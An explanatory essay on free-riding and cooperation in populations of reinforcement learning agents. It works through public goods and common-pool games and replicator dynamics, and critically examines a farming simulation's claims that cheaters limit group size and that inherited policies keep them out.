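# Free-riding in populations of reinforcement learning agents, and what keeps cooperation stable

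## Shared investment, free-riding and agents that learn

Free-riding means taking a share of something that others used their own effort or resources to produce. Economists and biologists have studied it for decades. It now concerns computer scientists too, because programs that learn from rewards also free-ride when they share the benefits of each other's efforts.

Suppose several agents farm a field together. Any of them can harvest the crop, even one that did no work. An agent that waters and weeds is a contributor, because it spends time and effort to produce something the whole group can use. An agent that only harvests is a cheater, or free-rider. If too many agents cheat, nobody tends the field and every agent goes hungry, including the cheaters.

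Psychologists call this kind of situation a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the standard definition: each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but all earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. One of its examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when the public advice was to cycle instead of driving. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes the drivers' exhaust anyway, so each resident did better to drive. But all of them were worse off than if they had all cycled.

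### The public goods game and the common pool

The simplest model of shared investment is the public goods game. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a version in which each of n agents holds an endowment of 1 and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor k and divides the result equally among all n agents, cheaters included. An agent's payoff is therefore

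(number of contributors × k / n), plus 1 if the agent kept its endowment.

With k = 2 and a group of 4, the payoffs are these:

| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each cheater earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 4 |

Every contribution raises the group total by 1, since it turns 1 into 2. In a group of 4, the giver gets back 2/4 = 0.5 and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64, about 0.03, and loses 0.97. Within any group, a cheater earns exactly 1 more than a contributor, because both receive the same share and the cheater also keeps its endowment. The game is a social dilemma whenever the multiplier k is larger than 1 and smaller than the group size n. If k is below 1, contributing reduces the group total, and if k is above n, contributors get back more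 than they give.

A field differs from this game in that a plant eaten by one agent is gone for the others. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how much one person's use takes away from another's. A weather forecast is a public good because it is hard to withhold and nobody uses it up. It is also hard to keep people from using fisheries, forests and groundwater, but each user leaves less for the rest. Ostrom calls these common-pool resources.

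Dawes puts numbers on the best-known example, Garrett Hardin's herders on a common pasture. Suppose bulls reach 1,000 pounds each when ten share the pasture, but only 900 pounds each when eleven do. A herder with one bull who adds the eleventh now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the total weight of cattle on the pasture falls by 100 pounds.

Willis and colleagues also have a common-pool game, in which damage carries over from one round to the next. An intensive agent takes an equal share of the stock, a restrained one takes half that, and what is left regrows. If all agents show restraint, the stock returns to its full level every round. If all harvest intensively even once, nothing is left to regrow and the resource is permanently lost. If half the group harvests intensively, a full stock falls to five eighths after one round, then shrinks by more than a quarter each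 round. A farmed field combines the two games, because weeding contributes to a public good and the resulting crop is a common pool.

### Learning from one's own rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. After each action the agent receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Rewards often come late, so the agent adds up the rewards that follow an action and gives later ones less weight. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a harvest worth 1 that arrives 40 steps after the weeding counts for 0.67 at the time of weeding. With γ = 0.9 it counts for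 0.015, so the agent has almost no reason to weed.

Standard theory assumes that an agent's surroundings follow fixed rules, which is no longer true when several agents are learning in the same field. Each agent trains on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, while the others are changing too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that this treatment is correct only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. An agent that first tries weeding while its neighbours strip the field bare will learn that weeding is useless. The same agent might have learned to weed if it had tried later, among neighbours who left some of the crop standing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) lists both this problem and the problem of assigning credit. After a good harvest, it is hard to work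 out how much of it each agent's labour produced.

Reinforcement learning agents usually have no single action called "contribute". In the farming simulation of *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents can move, pick things up, drop them, and harvest and protect plants, and farming is a long sequence of such steps. For cases like this, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. To test whether a two-player game is one, a researcher takes a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, lets them play each other over full episodes, and records four long-run payoffs: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for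 a defector facing a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game qualifies if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and there is a motive to defect. That motive can be either greed (T greater than R) or fear (P greater than S), whereas Dawes's definition requires both.

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea in two small video games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that regrow after a delay, and each can fire a beam that knocks the other out of the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired much more often where apples were scarce or knockouts were long. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and both receive a reward if they are near the prey when it is caught. Larger rewards for joint captures led to more joint hunting.

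When the researchers reduced each game to its four payoffs, both were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which greed and fear both favour defection. Yet some changes that made cooperation more likely in Gathering made it less likely in Wolfpack, so the four payoffs omit something that matters when agents have to learn. A weakness of the definition is that aggression comes in degrees, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a policy counts as defecting. Even so, recent work such as *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still uses sequential social dilemmas as its setting.

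### Invasion and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population. A rare strategy invades when it spreads because it earns more than the common one. Suppose a large population of contributors splits at random into groups of 4, with k = 2. A lone cheater earns 2.5, while almost all contributors are in groups without a cheater and earn 2, so cheating invades. In a population of cheaters, a lone contributor earns 0.5 while nearly everyone else earns 1, so contributing cannot invade.

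The replicator equation describes how fast this happens:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i in the present population, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

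In the public goods game with random groups, contributors and cheaters meet the same mix of partners on average, so they differ only in their own choice. A cheater keeps 1 and forgoes the k/n that its contribution would have brought back. If x is the share of contributors, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 − k/n), which is negative for any mixed population as long as k is less than n. With groups of 4 and k = 2, a population that starts with 1% cheaters has 50% after about 9 units of time and 99% after another 9. The equation cannot create a strategy that is absent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out, so a population made up entirely of contributors stays that way until a cheater is introduced.

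The replicator equation began as a model of animals that reproduce at different rates, but it also describes copying. Suppose each agent occasionally compares its earnings with those of another agent picked at random and, if the other earned more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Contributors and cheaters meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and multiplying this rate by the probability that the lower earner switches gives the equation.

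The replicator equation can describe a single agent learning from its own payoffs, without observing anyone else, as well as a population of agents that copy one another. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) shows this for a simple learning rule from psychology. The agent holds a probability for each action. After it plays an action and receives a payoff u (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), it moves that action's probability a fraction αu of the way to 1 and scales the other probabilities down to match. Suppose an agent cheats half the time, the payoff is 0.8 for cheating and 0.6 for contributing, and α is 0.1. If the agent cheats, its probability of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.54. If it contributes, that probability falls to 0.47. The average is 0.505, a rise of 0.005. This is α times the change given by the replicator equation when xᵢ is the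 probability of an action and f̄ is the agent's own average payoff.

The match holds only for very small learning steps and, as Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, over a fixed stretch of time. Deliberate exploration adds a term to the equation that pushes every action's probability back toward an even spread, so cheating never quite vanishes. With large steps, the different processes that give rise to the equation no longer behave alike. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared reproduction, copying and an individual learning rule in a simple game with two choices, where each choice pays less as more agents make it. Reproduction always settled down, copying settled in some versions of the game and became chaotic in others, and the individual rule nearly always became chaotic once its steps were large enough. *Exploration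 stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that most of these results also concern one-shot games in which actions don't change the environment. Where agents can change it, as with a field they can water or strip bare, the equation is best read as a guide to which way selection pushes.

### Individual learning, inheritance and copying

Individual learning is the trial-and-error process just described, in which an agent changes its policy using its own rewards. Social learning is any process in which an agent acquires behaviour from others, and two forms are relevant here.

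In policy inheritance, a new agent starts with a full copy of an existing agent's policy. The new agent does not need to know any agent's rewards, but rewards still affect which policies spread, because agents that earn more are copied more often. The new agent may then change the inherited policy through its own learning.

In payoff-biased copying, agents that already have a policy tend to copy those who earn more, so they must be able to see what others earn. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* mentions similar behaviour in guppies, which choose the food patches with higher returns, and in wild capuchins, which watch the most efficient tool users. In simulations, copying is often probabilistic. Under the rule that Willis and colleagues use, an agent picks a random peer and copies it with a probability that rises smoothly with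 the peer's earnings minus its own. They first rescale earnings so that 0 is the least an agent could earn and 1 the most. At their setting, the probability is 0.5 when the two have earned the same, and it peaks at 0.73, when the peer has earned 1 and the agent 0.

In large, well-mixed populations these processes can all lead to the same equation, but in a small group they can push behavior in opposite directions. For example, if four agents form one group that is also the whole population, and k = 5, a contribution returns 1.25 to its giver, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. If all four contribute, each earns 5. If one cheats, it earns 4.75 and the other three earn 3.75 each.

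An individual learner that tries cheating earns 4.75 instead of 5 and goes back to contributing. A payoff-biased copier among the other three sees the cheater earning 1 more than itself and starts to cheat too, and this can continue until all four cheat and earn 1 each. Under inheritance, the outcome depends largely on the payoff an agent needs to reproduce. If it needs 4.5, all four reproduce while everyone contributes, but once one agent cheats, only the cheater reproduces. Copying can favour contributors when there are many groups and some do visibly better than others. How much it favours them depends on assortment, the degree to which contributors meet contributors more often than cheaters do.

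## The agriculture simulation: cheaters in larger groups and inherited policies

Humans, ants, termites and beetles all took up farming independently. Hamon and colleagues built their farming simulation to study which conditions make farming likely to arise, and whether it can last when some members of a group eat the crop without tending it. Their agents start out behaving randomly. They get rewards for eating and small penalties for some actions, but no reward for farming itself, so they have to learn by trial and error that watering and weeding now lead to more food later.

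Agents learned to farm in small groups but not in groups of more than about five. Hamon and colleagues attribute the larger groups' failure to cheaters. When successful agents could pass their policies on to new agents, the population grew to 32 and kept farming. Hamon's doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes an earlier version of the simulation, with more detail on what individual agents did.

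### The field

The simulated world is a grid of 30 × 30 cells with a pond of 5 × 5 cells in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow there:

| Plant | How it spreads | Reward for harvesting it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | By seed, faster on watered ground | High if the ground has been wet |
| Weed | By seed, with an advantage over the crop | None |
| Wild plant | Appears at random, without any tending | Always 1 |

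Summer and winter last 20 steps each, so a full seasonal cycle takes 40 steps. An episode lasts 1,024 steps, after which the simulation starts again. Hamon and colleagues report 40 cycles per episode in one place and 25 in another, but the season lengths imply 25.

The crop and the weed grow in summer. In the last ten steps of summer they scatter seeds onto neighbouring cells, and when winter starts they die. At the start of the next summer each cell grows a crop plant, a weed or neither, depending on which seeds are lying there. The crop's score on a cell is

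α s₁ / (1 + β s₂)

where s₁ is the number of crop seeds, s₂ is the number of weed seeds, α is the crop's basic germination rate and β sets how strongly weed seeds hold the crop back. The weed has a score of the same form with the roles reversed, and the simulation converts the two scores into probabilities. To take made-up values, if α is 0.3 and β is 1, two crop seeds alone on a cell score 0.6. With three weed seeds beside them they score 0.15. An agent that pulls up weeds before they seed therefore makes it more likely that the crop will come up next year. In a field without agents, Hamon found, the crop dwindles over an episode until it has nearly disappeared.

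Water helps the crop in two ways. A crop plant on a watered cell counts double when the simulation works out whether nearby cells receive a crop seed, and it is also worth more at harvest. The reward for harvesting a crop plant, before a small fixed cost, is

(1 + W) / (1 + exp[−ξ(g − 1)])

where g is how far the plant has grown, from 0 to 1, ξ sets how steeply the reward rises with growth, and W is the number of steps in the current season for which the cell has been wet. A fully grown plant on dry ground is worth 0.5 by this formula, which is less than a wild plant. After ten wet steps it is worth 5.5. So most of what makes the crop valuable comes from work that some agent has done.

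### What agents can do

An agent can move one cell, pick up water or a seed, drop what it is carrying, harvest a plant or protect the plants around it. To water the field, it has to carry water from the pond to the crop and drop it there. To weed, it harvests a weed, which costs the same as any other harvest but brings no reward. In the thesis version, an agent can move and harvest in the same step, because weeding would otherwise take so much time that agents would struggle to learn its value.

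The fees for these actions are small, and an agent that farms mainly loses time it could have spent eating. The benefits stay in the ground, where any agent can collect them. Water in the thesis version has a 0.5% chance of evaporating at each step, so it lasts 200 steps on average, or five seasonal cycles. During that time, agents that never went to the pond can harvest the better crop.

The only defence against other harvesters is the protect action. Hamon describes it as stopping every agent from removing crop plants in the 3 × 3 block of cells around the protector for one step. An agent that wants to guard its plants for longer has to spend every step protecting them.

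### How the agents learn

Each agent observes an 11 × 11 square of cells around itself, along with what it is carrying and the time of the season. Its policy is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. The network takes in the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards and outputs a probability for each possible action. In the thesis version, it takes in the last 128 steps directly, a little more than three seasonal cycles.

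Hamon and colleagues train the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. After an agent has collected some experience, PPO estimates whether the rewards that followed each action were better or worse than expected. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, but limits the size of each change. If the limit is 20%, for example, raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value in one round of updates adds nothing to the training objective, so a single lucky harvest cannot overturn the policy. Another term in the objective rewards varied choices, so that the agent keeps exploring.

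Each agent has its own network and trains only on its own observations, actions and rewards. If an agent waters the field and others eat the result, PPO gives it no credit for the watering.

When an episode ends, the simulation resets the field and puts agents and seeds in new random places. Only the networks carry over, so even skilled farmers have to rebuild their field every episode. A full run has a million episodes, or about a billion steps.

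### When farming appears

In groups of four, agents learned to farm when the discount factor was high and wild food was scarce. Hamon and colleagues tested 16 combinations of these two settings and measured crop abundance, foraging, watering and weeding at the end of training. When wild plants were plentiful, agents kept walking around and eating them. They also kept walking around when wild plants were scarce but the discount factor was low, although there was little to find.

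According to the thesis, Hamon used discount factors of 0.85, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 in the earlier version, with three runs per combination of settings. Farming emerged fully only when the discount factor was very high. At 0.99, a harvest five seasonal cycles away keeps 13% of its value, compared with 82% at 0.999. Farming probably needs a high discount factor because much of its benefit comes from plants that seed more plants over several years, and from water that stays in the ground.

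Agents also needed to explore enough. In Hamon's runs, a stronger reward for varied behaviour made farming more likely, at least where wild food was scarce.

According to Hamon, farming would have earned agents more than foraging even in the settings where wild food was plentiful and they never discovered farming. They were stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a large change would make them better. An agent that has learned to forage well loses food when it tries carrying water for a few steps, and it gains only if it also learns to weed, replant and leave some crop standing to seed.

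In the successful runs, agents foraged at first and, after a long transition, were full-time farmers by about 500,000 episodes. During the transition they moved less, ate fewer wild plants and brought more water to the crop. They also removed more weeds, and the average number of weeds next to a crop plant fell. They learned to follow the seasons, weeding mainly in summer and spreading water and crop seeds in winter, whereas untrained agents acted much the same all year. In the thesis version, agents placed their field beside the pond. Hamon suggests that this made water easier to fetch and kept weeds from entering on one side.

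The thesis also contains figures for individual agents, which help show whether any of them cheated. In one run, a single agent brought all the water, while another did most of the planting and protecting but less of the weeding. Most successful runs had no such clear division of labour, and agents took part in nearly all the tasks. Hamon found no strong free-riding in groups of four, as every agent did at least some of the work. The reason is unknown, and Hamon suggests removing the protect action to see whether cheaters would then appear.

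### Farming as a lock-in

Archaeologists have found that societies seldom return to foraging once they depend on crops. To see whether the same happens to learning agents, Hamon and colleagues slowly lowered the growth rate of the wild plant during training and then raised it again. Agents foraged while wild plants were common and switched to farming when the plants became scarce. When wild plants became common again, the agents kept farming, and the crop continued to increase.

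This effect, where the same conditions lead to different behaviour depending on what came before, is called hysteresis. It follows fairly naturally from the local optimum. If farming yields more reward than foraging even when wild food is plentiful, agents that needed the shortage to discover farming have no reason to stop when the shortage ends.

Hamon and colleagues also wrote a reduced mathematical model without any learning, to check that hysteresis can arise from costs and benefits alone. The model tracks the share A of the population that farms, with everyone else foraging, and the shares of the ground that the crop, weed and wild plant cover, called P₁, P₂ and P₃. The share of farmers follows the replicator equation:

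dA/dt = A(1 − A)(π_A − π_F)

Here π_A is the payoff of a farmer and π_F is the payoff of a forager. Both benefit from the crop and from wild plants. Farmers also pay for weeding and tending, while foragers pay a search cost, s(P₃), that rises as wild plants become scarcer. With the values in the published run, the difference between the two payoffs comes to

π_A − π_F = s(P₃) − 0.7 − 0.6 P₁ − 0.54 P₂

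The crop term has a minus sign because, with these values, a forager benefits more than a farmer from the same amount of crop. Farming is therefore worthwhile only when the penalty for searching for wild food is large enough.

For any fixed growth rate μ, the share of ground under wild plants settles at μ / (μ + H), where H is the average rate at which agents come across wild plants and harvest them. The model sets this rate at 1 for foragers and 1.4 for farmers. In the published run μ falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and then returns to 1.2. This gives the following shares of ground under wild plants:

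| Population | μ = 1.2 | μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All foragers | 55% | 44% |
| All farmers | 46% | 36% |

The population starts as foragers, with wild plants on 55% of the ground. As growth slows, this share falls towards 44%, searching becomes hard and the whole population switches to farming. When growth recovers, wild plants cover only 46%, because farmers harvest them faster. Searching is then almost as hard as it was for the foragers when plants were scarcest, so nobody returns to foraging. They would return only if the growth rate rose past a second, higher threshold, which the run did not reach.

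The reduced model shows that lock-in is possible without learning, but the mechanism is probably different from the simulation's. In the simulation, trained farmers ate very few wild plants, whereas the model assumes that farmers harvest them at a higher rate than foragers. In the model, the crop also jumps when farming takes over and then slowly declines as wild plants recover, while in the simulation it keeps increasing.

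The model also barely represents cheating. Its foragers get some benefit from the crop without tending it, but they still spend effort searching for wild food. There is no separate cheater type that stays beside the field and harvests the crop without working. The equations do not include the number of agents, so they cannot explain why farming should fail in larger groups.

### Larger groups

In the full simulation, Hamon and colleagues varied both the number of agents and the growth rate of the wild plant, and again measured crop abundance, watering, foraging and weeding. Farming appeared only in groups of up to about five, and only where wild plants were scarce. Larger groups kept foraging.

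The limit on group size depended on how each episode began. When agents kept their positions from the end of the previous episode, instead of starting in random places, farming appeared in groups of up to about ten. Hamon and colleagues report that cheaters emerged in larger groups here too. Agents that stay in place may more often harvest plants they tended themselves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

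Hamon and colleagues attribute the limit to cheating. They argue that agents that eat the crop without watering or weeding become more common as the group grows, and the others no longer benefit from doing the work. This fits the setup well, since any agent can harvest the crop and each learns only from its own rewards. The published measurements are less direct evidence, because the group-size results for watering, foraging and weeding give the highest figure for any one agent in the group. A low watering figure shows that no agent watered much, but it doesn't show whether the group had one worker and many cheaters earlier in training, or whether no agent ever learned to farm.

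In a group of five, even the highest figure could mean either that all five agents watered or that one did all the watering while the other four ate the crop. The thesis's individual figures show that every agent did some work in groups of four, but they don't cover the larger groups in which cheating is supposed to take over.

In the group-size experiment, all agents began with random policies and learned at the same time, and farming did not appear. Cheating could explain this, but so could other difficulties of learning in a large group, such as working out whose effort produced a harvest. To observe an invasion in the strict sense, researchers would need a large group that already farms, with one agent that harvests a lot and works little. They could then compare the cheater's rewards with those of the others and see whether more agents start to behave like it.

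Later, 32 farmers lived on a grid of the same size, so the field has enough room and water for far more than five. This rules out a shortage of either as the explanation.

### How new agents inherit policies

Hamon and colleagues added reproduction and death to get past the limit. They describe this as a minimal form of social learning and chose it partly because archaeological evidence suggests that early farming spread mainly from person to person. Farming involves many steps that are hard to discover alone, and a new agent that inherits a working policy doesn't have to discover them.

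The procedure has four steps:

1. The agents live through an episode, and the simulation adds up each agent's rewards.
2. If an agent's total reaches an upper threshold and the population is below 32, the agent reproduces. In the next episode a new agent joins with an exact copy of its policy.
3. If an agent's total is at or below a lower threshold, the simulation removes it.
4. All the agents, old and new, continue to learn from their own rewards.

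If an episode has 10 agents, and 4 reach the upper threshold while 1 falls to the lower one, the next episode starts with 13. The population is limited to 32 only because every agent trains its own network, and larger populations would have needed too much computing power. In the thesis version, Hamon let the agents train for a short warm-up period before any of them could reproduce or die.

An agent's reproduction depends only on its total reward, whether it grew the food or took what others had grown. A cheater's policy, which harvests without working, can therefore spread in the same way as one that waters and weeds.

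A threshold also differs from a contest for the highest reward because the cheater's higher reward brings no advantage while the crop is plentiful enough for both a farmer and a cheater to reach the threshold. Each then produces one new agent. Once the field declines, the cheater may be the only one that still reproduces, as in the earlier example of four agents in a public goods game.

### What happened to the population and the crop

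The population grew to the limit of 32 where conditions favoured farming, and levelled off at about 15 where they did not. The thesis version behaved similarly. Each new agent caused a small drop in rewards, but rewards soon recovered and more agents reproduced. Foragers also multiplied quickly at first, then stopped when there were as many as the wild plants could feed. An extra farmer can produce more crop, but an extra forager cannot make wild plants grow faster.

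The amount of crop increased faster than linearly, and it kept rising after the population had reached 32. Without reproduction, the increase slowed and eventually stopped. Hamon and colleagues interpret this as positive feedback, in which more crop allows more agents to reproduce, and their descendants know how to farm and produce still more.

They conclude that social learning acts as a "firewall" against cheaters. When an episode goes well because many agents are farming, those agents reach the upper threshold and pass on their policies. Newcomers then start as farmers instead of as untrained agents who eat what they find. Successful farming can therefore spread before cheating undermines it, even though the rule doesn't distinguish farming from cheating.

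In the thesis, Hamon explained the same kind of growth more simply, writing that newcomers join the workforce and help produce more food. Hamon did not present copying there as a defence against cheaters. Both explanations may be true, but the one in the thesis does not require cheating to have ever been a serious threat in these runs.

### Does inheritance stop cheaters?

The results show that a large population can farm when it grows by copying, but not yet that copying keeps cheaters out. Population size and crop abundance are totals, so both could rise while a minority of the 32 agents did no work. To show that inheritance suppresses cheating, one would have to measure how much each agent works and eats, and check whether agents that work little become rarer over time.

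The comparison is harder to interpret because the populations started differently. Large groups without inheritance began with untrained agents that had to discover farming together, while populations with inheritance could grow from a smaller group. In the thesis, Hamon used the same training as in the four-agent experiments and added reproduction and death, so the populations with inheritance probably began at a size at which agents can learn to farm without copying. By the time the group was large, its new members were copies of agents that already knew how to farm. Inheritance may therefore have helped only by getting the population past the difficult stage of discovery, and not by limiting cheaters afterwards.

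The population limit of 32 gives some support to this reading. Once the population is full, an agent can reproduce only after another has died. Yet the crop kept increasing after the population reached the limit. Unless agents were dying and being replaced at a high rate, most of the 32 must have gone on farming while learning only from their own rewards. If cheating were as attractive to learners in large groups as Hamon and colleagues suppose, at least some agents should have learned to cheat by then, and the crop should have suffered.

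The lock-in result also fits this reading better. Four agents that have learned to farm keep farming under conditions in which they would not have learned it from scratch. Something similar may be true of group size. Perhaps 32 agents can sustain farming once they know how, but ten beginners cannot discover it because too few of them tend the field at the same time.

A direct test would be to train four agents until they farm, fill a field with 32 copies of them, and then turn off reproduction and death. Each agent would continue to learn from its own rewards. If farming broke down and agents began to eat without working, that would be good evidence that cheating invades large groups and that continued copying holds it back. If farming lasted, the group would not need protection against cheating, only a way to learn to farm.

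Other comparisons would help to separate the parts of the inheritance rule, and neither the paper's main text nor the thesis reports them:

- **Copying at random.** New agents would inherit the policy of a randomly chosen agent, regardless of its rewards. If the population still farmed, the benefit would come from passing on a working policy, and favouring successful agents would add little.
- **New agents without inheritance.** The population would grow at the same pace, but newcomers would start untrained. This would show whether gradual growth is enough by itself.
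- **One shared policy.** A fixed group of 32 would use and train a single network. Because every agent would have the same policy, no separate cheating policy could spread. If the group still failed to farm, cheating could not be the whole explanation for the group-size limit.
- **An inserted cheater.** Researchers would add an agent with a policy that harvests but never works, and count its descendants. This would test the claim about invasion most directly, since the rule copies cheaters on the same terms as farmers.

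Who benefits from a farmer's work also matters. As copies multiply, a farmer may be surrounded by agents with the same policy, so that its work feeds other farmers more often than cheaters. That could explain why a rule that does not depend on how agents get their food might still favour contributors, but whether this happens depends on where the copies live and which agents they meet, which Hamon and colleagues did not report.

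Hamon and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Agents cannot store food for the winter, and the crop cannot evolve to give higher yields as real crops did. Each new agent also copies its whole policy, including any tendency to cheat, from a single parent, so the simulation leaves out teaching and the combining of ideas from different agents. A farmer's child, in contrast, might learn to water from one neighbour and to weed from another.

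## Why free-riding grows with group size

A large group can leave its field untended for three reasons. Working may not increase an agent's own reward, because more agents share the food it produces. Working may increase its reward but be hard to discover, because each agent's reward depends mostly on what the others do. Or the group may learn to work and then lose its contributors to cheating. Hamon and colleagues blame cheaters for the failure of farming in groups of more than about five agents, but only the third process is an invasion, because it requires a group that already works.

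The remedy depends on why agents don't work. If they gain nothing by working, they need a larger share of what they produce. If they would gain from working but never discover this, they need better training or a working policy to start from, and protection against cheaters would not help them.

### When work stops paying the worker

Suppose a piece of work costs the worker c and produces food worth b, which n agents share equally. The worker gets back b/n, so the work pays for itself if

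b/n > c, which is the same as n < b/c.

Suppose weeding a patch costs the weeder 1 and adds 6 to a harvest that the group shares equally. The weeder gets back 1.2 in a group of five and 0.86 in a group of seven. Both groups gain from the weeding, but only the group of seven faces a social dilemma, because a selfish agent in the group of five would weed anyway. If the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) for farming were a little above five, one would therefore expect a limit of five agents even without cheaters invading. Hamon and colleagues do not estimate this ratio.

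Equal sharing is a simplification. A worker that eats a fraction s of what it grows gains from working when s is greater than c/b, whatever the size of the group. This could be why the limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions between episodes.

Each additional worker also tends to add less benefit than the last. Say the first weeder adds 12 to the harvest, the second 6 and the third 3, and weeding reduces an agent's own reward by 1. If the harvest is shared equally, two agents gain by weeding in a group of five, only one does in a group of ten, and none do in a group of thirteen. As a group grows, incentives alone can therefore reduce the work gradually, leaving a few agents working and the rest benefiting from it well before the work stops altogether.

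In the public goods game, contributions are multiplied by k and split equally among n players, so a contributor gets back k/n of each unit it puts in. Learning agents can cooperate even when k is below n and contributing loses money in a single round. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) placed 10,000 learners on a grid and had them play in groups of five. Each learner kept a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action and usually picked the action with the highest estimate. Cooperation appeared once k reached about 3.29, when a contributor got back only 0.66 of each unit. This may be because the game repeats, so a contribution can bring rewards later by influencing what the neighbours do.

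Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, studied repeated N-person dilemmas in groups of different sizes. Contributing cost 1 and the multiplier was 2. The agents learned over 20,000 rounds, and most remembered something about the previous round, such as their own action and the majority's. Cooperation fell for every type of agent as the group grew. It rose when agents gave more weight to future rewards, and with one type of agent it ranged from under 10% to almost 80% depending on how much the agents explored.

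In a two-player game, an agent can punish a cheater by refusing to contribute next time. In a larger group, that refusal hurts everyone, which Barbosa and colleagues see as a reason cooperation is harder. Their experiment cannot isolate this effect because the multiplier stayed at 2, so an agent's return on its own contribution also fell, from 1 in a group of two to 0.4 in a group of five.

The most cooperative agents in the study knew how many others had contributed in the last round, and they contributed more than 80% of the time. Groups of five tended to settle with four contributors and one permanent free-rider. If one of the four failed to contribute, cooperation usually collapsed within a few rounds. Once nobody was contributing, each agent started again with a probability of about 0.6.

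### When agents cannot see the effect of their own work

Even where work pays, an agent has to notice that it does. Take the public goods game with k = 2, and suppose that each of the other agents contributes half the time, at random. An agent's own contribution adds k/n to its share of the pool. The contributions of the other n − 1 agents make that share vary from round to round, with a standard deviation of

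(k/n) × √(n − 1) / 2.

The ratio of the agent's own effect to this noise is 2/√(n − 1). The multiplier cancels, so a more productive pool does not make the effect easier to detect.

| Group size | Own effect, in standard deviations of the noise | Trials of each action needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 30 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 126 |

The last column gives the number of rounds the agent needs of each kind, contributing and not contributing, before the expected difference is twice its standard error. An agent in a group of 64 needs 21 times as many rounds as one in a group of 4.

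This calculation covers only the benefit of contributing. The agent also gives up 1 every time it contributes, which is easy to detect. In a group of 64, the net loss of 0.97 is nearly eight times the noise, so learners in the plain public goods game easily learn that free-riding gives them a higher reward. Noise prevents cooperation only where contributing would benefit the agent overall but the agent can't detect that benefit. Farming may be such a case, because its benefits come late and also depend on the neighbours' work.

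The same problem affects policy gradient methods, such as PPO. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) considers agents that all receive one common reward. The other agents add variance to each agent's updates in proportion to their number, so each update needs more experience to stay equally accurate. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that, in a simple cooperative game, the chance of an update going in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The farming agents had separate rewards, so their problem was probably milder.

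### Noise can also hide the advantage of cheating

In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) had five Q-learners play a public goods game. Contributing subtracted 1 from an agent's reward and added k to the reward of every group member, including the contributor. An agent therefore loses 0.1 by contributing when k = 0.9 and gains 0.1 when k = 1.1. Because k is a per-member amount, a larger group would not reduce the contributor's return.

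Mintz and Fu averaged the agents' behaviour over 100 runs of 500 rounds each. When agents learned quickly and gave little weight to the future, they contributed 85% of the time even at k = 0.9, about as often as at k = 1.1. Mintz and Fu attribute this to each agent's payoff depending mostly on the other four. If those four contribute half the time, their choices make the payoff vary with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the agent has difficulty detecting the 0.1 difference made by its own choice.

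But noise alone would leave the agents contributing about half the time. Mintz and Fu also give an equation that averages out chance, and with these settings it predicts about 45%. The rest probably comes from feedback between the agents. If all five happen to contribute, each earns 3.5 and comes to favour contributing so strongly that it rarely tries anything else, so it seldom learns that cheating would have earned it 3.6. If all five cheat, each earns 0, forms no strong preference and keeps experimenting, so joint cheating doesn't sustain itself the way joint contribution can.

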